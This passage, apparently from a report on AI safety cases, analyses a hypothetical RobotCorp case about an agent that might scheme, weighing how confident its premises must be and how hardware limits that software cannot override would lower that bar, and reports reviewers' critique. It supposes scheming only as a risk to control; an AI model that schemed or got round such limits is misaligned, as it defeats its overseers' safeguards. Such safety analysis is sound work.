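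If a false premise in the argument about scheming always led to harm, the formula at the beginning of this section would require RobotCorp to be more than 99.9975 per cent confident in its premises to meet the target. RobotCorp also proposed physical limits on the robots that no software can override. If these prevented harm in 99 out of 100 such situations, the required confidence would fall to 99.75 per cent, provided that nothing disables both the limits and the other controls. RobotCorp had no evidence for either figure, because it had not yet built or tested most of the controls.

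Barrett and colleagues rate the missing derivation as a moderate problem and several other defeaters as more serious. Because of these problems, they changed the decision the safety case was meant to support. RobotCorp's managers would now decide whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent.
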